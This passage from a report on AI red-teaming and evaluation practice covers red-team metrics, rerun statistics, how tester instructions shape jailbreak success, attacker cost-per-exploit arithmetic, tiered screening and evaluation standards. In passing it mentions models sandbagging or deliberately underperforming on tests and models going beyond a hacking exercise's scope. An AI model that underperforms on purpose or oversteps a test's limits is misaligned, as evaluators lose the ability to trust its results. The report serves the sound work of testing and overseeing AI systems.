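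4. It should be new to the shop. Testers can compare it with known flaws and published attacks.
5. It should add to the coverage of the exercise. A hundred ways of getting an address leave refund fraud untested, so testers need to record which kinds of harm they tried and how hard.
6. It should be usable for a fix. Engineers need the model version, the settings and the whole conversation to trace the cause, and a way to check that their repair worked.

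Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure most of these at once in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their system starts from known attack prompts, uses a language model to write and mutate new ones, and scores the answers using keyword rules, comparisons with known failures and signs of odd behaviour. It looks for six kinds of failure, including data leaks, sandbagging and misuse of tools. They ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and judged the results by six metrics.

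| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Distinct confirmed findings per unit of time | Whether the findings matter |
| Coverage score | How many of the six categories produced a finding | Harms outside the six, and how thoroughly the system searched each one |
| Severity distribution | The spread of a composite score that includes severity | Severe findings that do badly on the rest of the score |
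| False-positive rate | How often the detector raises a false alarm, estimated from a sample that experts check | Real failures that the detector never flagged |
| Reproducibility rate | The share of findings that testers can trigger again | Whether an attack works every second time or every fiftieth |
| Novelty score | Distance from the starting prompts and public benchmarks | Whether an unfamiliar prompt exposes a new weakness or an old one |

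The severity metric has the most serious problem. Experts score each finding from 1 to 10 for severity (S), breadth (B, how easily similar prompts trigger it), novelty (N) and reproducibility (R), and the composite is

F = 0.4S + 0.2B + 0.2N + 0.2R

Wei and colleagues call a finding high-severity if F is at least 7. A finding with a severity of 4 and a 9 for everything else qualifies with exactly 7.0, while one with the maximum severity of 10 and a 3 for everything else gets 5.8 and doesn't. By this measure, 21 of the system's 47 findings were high-severity, but that figure doesn't show how many could do serious harm. A developer deciding what to repair first should look at the severity scores separately.

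The coverage score is a useful check on the number of findings. When the researchers removed the requirement to cover different categories, the system still found 44 failures, but they came from only two of the six categories. If a team had reported only the total, its system would have looked almost as successful as it did with the requirement. However, the score counts a category as covered after a single finding.

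Whether a finding is real can depend on how the testers define the failure. The data-leak category includes cases in which the model invented realistic personal details. Wei and colleagues argue that such details can still mislead people or be misused. That is reasonable, but a chatbot that invents addresses has a different problem from one that reveals real ones, and would need a different fix.

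None of the six metrics measures how useful a finding is for fixing the problem. In a separate test, the researchers replayed their most certain findings against defences such as filters and monitors. Combined defences blocked more of the attacks but needed more computing power and could block harmless requests. Because an attacker can reword a blocked prompt, testers would also have to try new versions of the attack to show that a repair fixed the underlying weakness.

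### Why testers should rerun an attack

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer once may fail on the next try. A red team that tries many prompts and keeps the successful ones will collect some that worked by chance along with those that work reliably.

Suppose an automated red team sends 1,000 different prompts once each. Twenty of them work half the time, and the other 980 work 1% of the time. The team should expect about ten successes from each group. If it reports every success as a finding, the developer's engineers will need a great many tries to reproduce about half of the findings.

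Rerunning each successful prompt 20 times would separate strong prompts from weak ones. A strong prompt has a better than 99% chance of working at least five times, while a weak one has almost no chance of doing so. The team should leave the original success out of the new count, because they selected the prompt for having worked. They can then report, for example, that an attack succeeded in 12 of 20 reruns, which puts its real success rate between about 39% and 78%.

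The developer also needs that rate to check a repair. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails 20 times in a row, the repair has almost certainly weakened it. If it used to work 1% of the time, 20 failures in a row would happen 82% of the time without any repair, and even 300 in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

A finding can matter even if the attack rarely succeeds. An attacker with a script can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, and a rare failure could be disastrous if it involved a weapon. Rerunning a prompt shows how persistent an attacker would have to be. It doesn't correct for an automated judge that makes the same mistake every time, so a person should also read some of the answers.

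### How instructions affect the findings

A successful rerun shows that a particular attack works, but not that another team would have found it. In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on early systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. It found no agreement on what red teams should look for, who should belong to them or what they should report. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. The paper accepted that red-teaming was useful, since every exercise had exposed behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But it objected to treating such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk, which it said came close to "security theater".

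The paper also described a dilemma about instructions. Detailed ones may steer testers towards problems the organisers already expect, while vague ones may produce findings with little relevance to real use. Michael Feffer, who led that review, has since tested how much the instructions matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, such as length, the expertise required, time limits and rewards. Some were a single line and others several hundred words. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks.

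For the experiment, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

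A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the red-teamer. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and refined them automatically against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A judge model assessed 20,812 of them, because the other runs failed for technical reasons.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
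| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The average effect of detail hides large differences between harms. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often (22.7%, against 20.7% for the broadest). For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and specific ones only 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think naming a notorious danger such as ricin makes the model refuse. But an organiser who wants to know about ricin still has to ask about it, and the lower success rate is useful information about the safeguard.

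The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker. The researchers paired every level of detail with every template, but some templates had worked examples and others didn't. There were only five templates, so those with examples may have done better for some other reason. Length has a similar problem, because the researchers didn't set it but measured it after the rewriting.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model that they did not name. When they used it as the target, attacks succeeded less often, and detail, examples and definitions still had statistically significant effects, but length did not (p = 0.33). When the frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, success rates rose, and the effects of detail and length remained. The effects of examples and definitions were significant only without controlling for other differences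 between the templates; with those controls, the p-values were 0.083 and 0.18. They describe all four effects as replicated, but only the effect of detail was significant in every version of the analysis.

They also conclude that the instructions account for nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of target. That holds for the five open-weight models, where a typical difference between targets changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.3. When they added the frontier model, the factor rose to about 5.7. Instructions may therefore matter nearly as much as the choice of target when the targets have similar safeguards, but probably much less when one is far better protected.

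All the red-teamers were simulated, whereas a person may skim long instructions, get bored, ask an organiser what counts as harm, or ignore the brief and follow a hunch. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with people, so the percentages shouldn't guide the design of a human exercise. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded but not how much the successes mattered. In one illustration, very specific instructions about physical harm led to a request for a technical account of building an explosive, while equally specific instructions about autonomy led to a request for a short poem about a hacker stealing a film's source code.

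Even with these limits, the study supports publishing the testers' instructions with the results, or at least describing them along the 13 dimensions if the full text would help attackers. A report may list few psychological harms because the model rarely causes them, or because nobody told the testers to look for them.

### Experts, the public and automated attackers

The choice of testers also affects what an exercise finds. In the early exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Subject experts had more time and examined fewer, harder problems in more depth. Automated attackers could send many more prompts, but the software that detected successful attacks was trained on existing collections of offensive text, so it could miss other kinds of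 harm.

These differences partly reflect how the organisers set up the exercises. A member of the public with two weeks and a good briefing might find something quite different, but none of the six gave a large public team that much freedom.

The best argument for involving the public is that people know things about their own lives that a developer's staff do not. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. The first, with the US standards institute NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. For the second, the organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers and had them test office software at a security conference. The third, with a Singapore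 government agency, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise is the strongest case for public red-teaming. An engineer elsewhere may not recognise an insult that depends on a local stereotype, and translating an English test won't necessarily reveal it. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks and showed where more work was needed. They don't count the findings or compare them with what experts found on the same systems, so their paper supports public red-teaming as a way to widen coverage, but gives no evidence that it finds more problems or worse ones. Some tasks in the first exercise, such as getting a film guide to reveal an ending, had little to do with serious harm.

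The case for automation has stronger quantitative support, but the comparison is narrow. With the same number of queries, Wei and colleagues' system found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B, an earlier automated method found 23, and three human experts found 12. The experts found no failures in one of the six categories, misleading chains of reasoning. A limit on queries suits software better than people, because an expert may spend many messages building up to one attack. The system's designers had also chosen the six categories and built the detector for them. The result is good evidence that automation can search a defined set of problems quickly, but it does little to show who would first notice a problem that nobody had defined.

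The totals also don't show whether the system found the experts' 12 failures. If it missed half of them, the developer would have good reason to keep paying for experts. Organisers should therefore publish how much the findings of different teams overlap, which also allows a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

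n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose experts find 12 flaws and a public team finds 15, including 6 of the experts' 12. The public team found half of the experts' flaws, so its 15 may be about half of all the flaws, which gives a total of 30. Together the teams found 21, so they missed about nine. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams often miss problems and that researchers have questioned how reproducible the results are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red-teaming effective at finding vulnerabilities but agrees that teams sometimes miss them. It considers the work particularly difficult where several AI agents interact, since a system that behaves safely in a simple setting may fail in a more complex one.

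According to the same document, the most advanced red-teaming now mixes manual and automated attacks. The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 worked this way, with experts devising a trick and software applying it on every turn. It might be sensible for the public and outside specialists to suggest harms the developer hasn't thought of, for experts to work out how to cause them, and for software to generate variations and rerun the attacks. Nobody has yet shown that this approach finds more serious problems for the same effort than any one group working alone.

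### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A red-team finding does little good if the developer ignores it. In all six of the early exercises, the red team found harmful behaviour, but no developer decided against releasing the model. Releasing the models may have been reasonable if the developers could fix the problems, but they often published too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell.

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders tested AI models. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports cover evaluations in general, including red-teaming, and contain 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

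Most of those findings were not warnings that a particular company could act on. The researchers kept 211 that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not qualify, and neither would a new filter that the company never linked to the outside test.

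The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The study found evidence that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious warnings that have no public record of a response. A company may repair a flaw without announcing it, to avoid embarrassment or drawing attackers to older versions. It may already have known about the problem and been working on a fix, or several outside reports may have contributed to one change. If companies had quietly repaired half of these 154 flaws, they would have acted on 57% of the findings, and the public record would be the same.

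Confidentiality also makes responses harder to trace. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside assessments often take place under confidential contracts and that assessors often don't report their methods. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but needed the company's approval to publish results from confidential testing before release (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The 449 reports may therefore omit some of the most useful findings, including flaws that a company fixed before anyone else could see them.

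The other 14% may be too favourable in a different way. Adding a safeguard and crediting the outside testers counts as a response, but it doesn't prove the safeguard works. A company may also have had good reasons to reject a finding, as Anthropic may have had with the 11 possible breaks Trajectory Labs reported. The lack of a repair alone doesn't show whether the company was careless or reasonably disagreed.

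The study rightly concludes only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside testing as a check on developers, because a check that works only in private can't reassure the public. Companies could remove much of the doubt by publishing a short record for each serious finding, with their reasons if they reject it. If they make a fix, the record could state how often the attack worked before and after it, and whether the original testers had tried to get around it.

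## What evaluations cost and how to spend a limited budget

Most ways of making an evaluation more trustworthy also make it more expensive. Running each attack 20 times instead of once takes 20 times as many prompts, and hiring a second red team to find what the first one missed roughly doubles the cost. Evaluators and developers therefore have to decide which evidence is worth paying for.

### What evaluators pay for

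*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, divides the burden of an evaluation into resources and intrusiveness. Resources cover both building and running the test. Intrusiveness is how far the test interferes with the developer's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of a model. In practice, the main burdens are computing, expert time, building tasks, human participants, delay to a release and the risk created by the test itself.

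Published price data is incomplete. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects cost figures for benchmarks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the price of an automated search for software flaws. *PyRIT* (2024), a paper on a red-teaming tool, records how long Microsoft's red team spent on one job.

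| Method | Example | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmark | One agent on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants | $8 to $2,829 |
| Agent benchmark with long tasks | One agent replicating the 20 research papers in PaperBench | About $9,500 |
| Automated search for flaws | 1,000 runs on the OpenBSD operating system | Under $20,000 |
| Open-world evaluation | The CRUX iPhone app | About $1,000 |
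| Expert red-teaming | Microsoft's team preparing prompts and testing several models | Six weeks |
| Human uplift trial | Hong and colleagues' 153 beginners | $1.9 million |

Computing costs rise quickly when evaluators want reliable results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents in a standard way, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Spending more on a single run doesn't necessarily produce a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of the tasks right, while another that cost $171 got 42%.

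According to Hugging Face, researchers can cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best general method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These methods preserve rankings, but they can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one of 14,000 questions, a random sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of including that question.

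Evaluations need expert time to check results as well as to produce them. After Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of apparent flaws in widely used software, Anthropic hired security professionals to check the reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports, but Anthropic still paid for a person to read every report it sent.

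How long an evaluation delays a release depends on the method. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish automated comparisons within days, while testing for particular dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole attack takes more resources. If a new model would earn $10 million a week (an invented figure), a two-week test postpones $20 million of revenue, far more than the price of an uplift trial. Some developers shorten the wait by switching on precautionary safeguards and giving a limited group access while testing continues.

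The test can also create risks, as the UK institute's hacking exercise did when models went beyond its scope. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic had to keep a large collection of possible attacks secret.

### What a success costs an attacker

Suppose each try at an attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If the tries are independent, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average, so the cost per successful attempt is

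c/p

If each try costs an attacker $5 and has a 2% chance of success, a success costs $250 on average. Fifty tries, for $250, give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 149 tries, or $745.

If each attempt costs $5, a model with a 2% success rate produces a working exploit for $250 on average. An attacker who could sell that exploit for $10,000 would make a large profit, and would break even at a success rate of 0.05%. Yet a 2% success rate can look like failure in a report, and an evaluator who made 20 attempts at that rate would see no successes about two-thirds of the time and might conclude that the model couldn't do it.

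Dividing the cost of an attempt, c, by the success rate, p, leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt worked. If each check costs k, the cost per success is (c + k)/p. An exploit that costs $5 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs $250 per success without checking, but $2,750 if each check costs $50. A program can check many exploits for almost nothing, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a model's advice works, so a low success rate is less useful to an attacker in biology.

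Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this cost for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money, so each successful attack has a monetary value. In October 2025 the researchers ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, in a simulated copy of the blockchain.

The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each. Two of them, or 0.07%, produced a working exploit. Each exploit therefore cost $1,738 on average and would have brought in $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

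Two successes are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, the long-run cost per success could be from about $480 to $14,000, so the attack might be very profitable or lose a lot of money. The $3,476 also covers only model use, not the wages of the people who built the agent. But Xiao and colleagues chose the contracts with simple filters, and a real attacker could save money by skipping more of those unlikely to have a flaw.

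The agents were tested only in simulation, so they couldn't steal anyone's money. But the researchers found no way to contact the developer of one of the two contracts, and four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker independently found it too and took about $1,000.

Evaluators can make an attack look far too cheap by counting only the run that worked. One run on OpenBSD found a serious 27-year-old flaw for less than $50. But nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it, so the cost of finding it was closer to the $20,000 spent on all of them. That money also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars if they all count as successes.

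### Experts or more prompts

The same kind of arithmetic can help a developer decide when to hire experts. In Kaur's example, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The number of benchmark prompts needed to match the evidence from one unsuccessful campaign by this team depends on how rare the harm is.

The table uses an invented price of $0.05 a prompt. As in the earlier calculations, the acceptable system has half the harm rate of the unsafe one. The figure of 4,400 prompts comes from Kaur, and the others follow from the same formula.

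| How often the unsafe system does harm | Clean answers needed | Cost at $0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 prompts | 440 | $22 |
| Once in 1,000 | 4,400 | $220 |
| Once in 10,000 | 44,000 | $2,200 |
| Once in 100,000 | 440,000 | $22,000 |
| Once in a million | 4.4 million | $220,000 |

If an expert campaign costs $20,000, also an invented price, the benchmark is cheaper for any harm that occurs more often than about once in 91,000 prompts. Getting the same evidence from experts would cost about 90 times as much for a harm expected once in 1,000 prompts, but one-eleventh as much for a harm expected once in a million.

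The comparison depends heavily on how good the experts are. If they succeeded against only half of unsafe systems and still succeeded against 10% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign would be much weaker evidence, and the break-even point would move to about once in 340,000 prompts. A developer can't assume that a team has a 90% detection rate. Measuring the rate with ten trial campaigns against models known to be unsafe would cost $200,000, at $20,000 each, but the developer could use the result to interpret many later campaigns.

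People would also have to review the answers that the benchmark's judge flags. Among 4.4 million harmless answers, a judge that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 would flag about 440, which would take one person 37 hours to read at five minutes each. A large developer could afford $220,000, so the main obstacle may be writing 4.4 million prompts different enough to count as independent trials.

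For common failures, then, a developer should usually buy more prompts. Experts are worth their price when a failure is so rare among ordinary requests that no affordable set of prompts is likely to trigger it, and the experts have some idea of where to look. If they know no better than anyone else where to look, their detection rate will be low and they will have no advantage over more prompts.

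### Tests that stop being informative

A benchmark can take months to build and then saturate almost immediately, meaning that leading systems score too high for it to separate them. If a $1 million benchmark helps evaluators judge 20 models before it saturates, it costs $50,000 per model. If it saturates after four models, the cost is $250,000 per model.

Harder tests tend to cost more because people, as well as models, have to do the tasks. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of work. At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, that is $480,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or testing a model.

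Even elaborate tests can lose value quickly. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* describes the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished it in 1 of 10. The test could still distinguish models by success rate, but it could no longer support the claim that public models were unable to complete such an attack.

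This leads to a serious argument against relying on benchmarks to rule out dangerous capabilities. A benchmark can reassure a developer only while models fail it, because a perfect score doesn't show the limit of what they can do. Developers can write harder tasks, but models may improve before the tasks are ready. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it grows about tenfold in a year. A test that takes a year to build would need tasks more than ten times as long as models can finish when the work begins, or models would be able to finish them by the time the test was ready.

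In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do the job, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have more reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff than a test they can rerun.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) is more optimistic about building new tests. It argues that the obsolete benchmarks share four features: their tasks use only text, take a person a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and can be done better by human experts than by AI. Researchers can still build informative tests by giving up at least one of these features, though this takes more time and money.

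Some replacements can be cheap. In one informal test, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right in spring 2026. For longer tests, Epoch suggests runs of strategy games or very large programming projects. Where answers are hard to grade, evaluators can use judges who already assess human work. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, graded AI systems' solutions. Evaluators can also set problems that no human has solved but whose answers a program can check.

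These tests would help track progress, but only some would help rule out a danger. A model that can't follow a furniture diagram may still be able to write an exploit. Failing to solve an open problem in mathematics is poor evidence that a model can't help a beginner in a laboratory, because the beginner needs something much easier. Long, realistic tasks that resemble the threat are more relevant, but they are among the most expensive to build and grade.

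A saturated test is still useful as a warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a model gets past every obstacle evaluators can identify, developers may add precautionary safeguards or move to a fuller simulation. A developer that can't rule out a capability can therefore act as if the model has it. The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, but they could cost less than another year of building tests.

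### What to pay for first

France's institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, money or expertise. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether more thorough ones are justified, and state the limits of the results.

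Checking first whether a test's result could change a decision can save the most money. A test with a 10% chance of preventing a $1 million mistake is worth up to $100,000. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however well designed it is. For example, a developer that has already decided to use its strongest safeguards on a new model would probably learn more from attacking those safeguards than from testing the model's skill again.

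This rule would discourage exploration if applied too strictly. Nobody can name in advance the decision that an unexpected finding will affect, and some of the most useful red-teaming finds problems nobody had thought to look for. It makes sense to keep part of the budget for testers who have no specific question to answer.

Mougan and colleagues draw similar advice from European law, which bars regulators from imposing burdens out of proportion to their purpose. They say a regulator should require an evaluation only if it gives enough information about the risk to be useful, no less burdensome test would do the job equally well, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. A test that is reasonable to require of a large company can be excessive for a small developer.

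One recommended approach is to test in tiers. Evaluators begin with cheap methods and can stop if a model clearly fails simplified tasks, since it is unlikely to succeed under harder real conditions. They move to more demanding tests if the results are unclear, the model scores close to the maximum, or there are signs of danger.

Their example is a model that might help criminals find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, points the model to the code containing a planted flaw. Because this task is much easier than a real attack, failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more statistically reliable results, apparently at the highest price. A regulator might require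 only HonestCyberEval unless it had reason to worry.

Suppose a full test costs $50,000 per model and a screening test costs $1,000. Giving 20 models the full test would cost $1 million. Screening all 20 and giving the full test only to the four that looked worrying would cost $220,000. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the screen misses among the other 16.

### When a cheap screen misses the danger

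The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how a small screen could miss a rare capability. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred tries, even though the task left out the browser's other defences. If "several hundred" means 300, the success rate was about 0.7%, and a screen of 20 tries would have found nothing 87% of the time. But at $5 a try, an attacker would have paid only about $750 per exploit.

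When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Even if that had taken 900 tries, the same screen of 20 tries would have included at least one success 99% of the time. Small screens can therefore detect large jumps in ability, provided evaluators run them on every new model instead of relying on its predecessor's score.

In defence of tiered testing, Mougan and colleagues allow evaluators to stop only after a convincing failure, and 20 unsuccessful tries are not convincing if a 0.7% success rate would matter. The cost per success gives a way to decide how many would be. By the rule of three, n clean tries put an upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate, at 95% confidence. The lower bound on the attacker's cost per success is then

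c ÷ (3/n) = nc/3

If every try fails, the lower bound on an attacker's cost is a third of what the evaluator spent. To show that an exploit would cost an attacker more than $1,000, an evaluator therefore has to spend about $3,000 on failed tries, whatever each try costs. This assumes that the attacker has no better method than the evaluator and pays the same price per try.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. If evaluators had screened the smart-contract agent on 50 of the 2,849 ordinary contracts, they would have had about a 97% chance of finding nothing. Contracts with known flaws would have made a much better screen. When Xiao and colleagues gave ten models up to eight tries at each of 405 such contracts, the models together exploited 207. A screen should be easier than the real attack, so that a model with even a small chance of carrying out the attack does visibly well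 on the screen.

Even an easy task gives false reassurance if the set-up is broken. In one case, a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score can justify more testing, because the cause may be a fault or a model that is deliberately underperforming. For the same reason, AISI advises evaluators to keep quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited. Reading the transcripts from a screen of 20 failed tries takes a few hours at most.

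## Proposed standards and the dispute over who applies them

Evaluators mostly decide for themselves whether to read those transcripts, and readers of a published score often can't tell whether anyone did. Four documents set out what a good evaluation, or a good report of one, should contain: a draft from the US standards institute NIST, guidance from the international network of government bodies, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a reporting standard called STREAM.

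### What the documents require

In January 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on best practices for automated benchmarks. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary in the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An evaluator who follows them first writes down what the test should measure and how people will use the result, then checks whether the chosen benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy for it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) lists other recommendations, such as reporting a margin of error, making no claim broader than the test supports, and thinking carefully before giving a model internet access.

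Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST's list of announcements in early December showed no final version. The institute has meanwhile published drafts on other methods. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one from August that helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. The newest, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November, is about measuring uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

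Researchers at Princeton University liked the structure of the benchmark draft but thought it treated repeated runs too much as a question of cost. They wanted NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement. They also wanted claims to depend on how people will use the system, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when nobody does.

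The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. For fairness, the network says evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may prompt the models differently to find out what each can do at its best. Evaluators should also keep full logs, including the judge's, along with the model version, the hosting company, the settings and the exact version of the test code. The network considers it best practice to write and approve a test plan before running the test.

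The guidance, which nobody is penalized for ignoring, does not cover red-teaming, human uplift trials, open-world evaluations, tests of what models tend to do, or how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it and still have no guidance on how to judge whether safeguards work or whether a score is a reason for concern.

The EU's code has the most legal weight. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and Appendix 3 sets out how companies that sign the code must evaluate them. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both external validity and internal validity (results that are sound within the test itself). Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, and companies must test their safeguards under attack. Testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power, access to the version of the model with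 the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Companies must bring in independent outside evaluators as well, unless they searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Saturated benchmarks could make the second exemption too generous. To claim it, a company must show, among other things, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks. If both models score 98% on an easy test, the new one meets this condition even if it is far more capable. The company must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, but it makes that judgment itself.

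Signing the code is voluntary, while the EU's AI Act is law. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A company could therefore ignore Appendix 3 without breaking the law if it could convince the regulator that its own testing was adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

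The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has begun to use its powers, but the requests don't yet show how strictly it will judge an evaluation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed voluntary checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers at several institutes wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though the researchers think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Many of its items are basic details, such as the number of test questions, the model version and the number of runs. Others concern judgment, including what score would have ruled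 a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

### One report under four standards

Suppose a developer publishes the following evidence about a new model. The model answered 82 of 200 virology questions correctly (41%), while experts averaged 50%. Another language model graded the answers. An outside firm spent five working days with the public version and found nothing alarming. The developer concludes that the model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon.

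The report doesn't mention that the model took the test once, with its safeguards on, and refused 40 of the questions.

| Document | What a reader using it would find missing |
|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | A margin of error, a reason for treating quiz questions as a measure of help to beginners, and a conclusion no wider than the test |
| International network's guidance | Whether the safeguards were on, how often the grading model agreed with people, and the settings and logs |
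| EU code, Appendix 3 | A test without safeguards, elicitation to match a real attacker's, a serious attack on the safeguards, and enough time and access for the outside firm |
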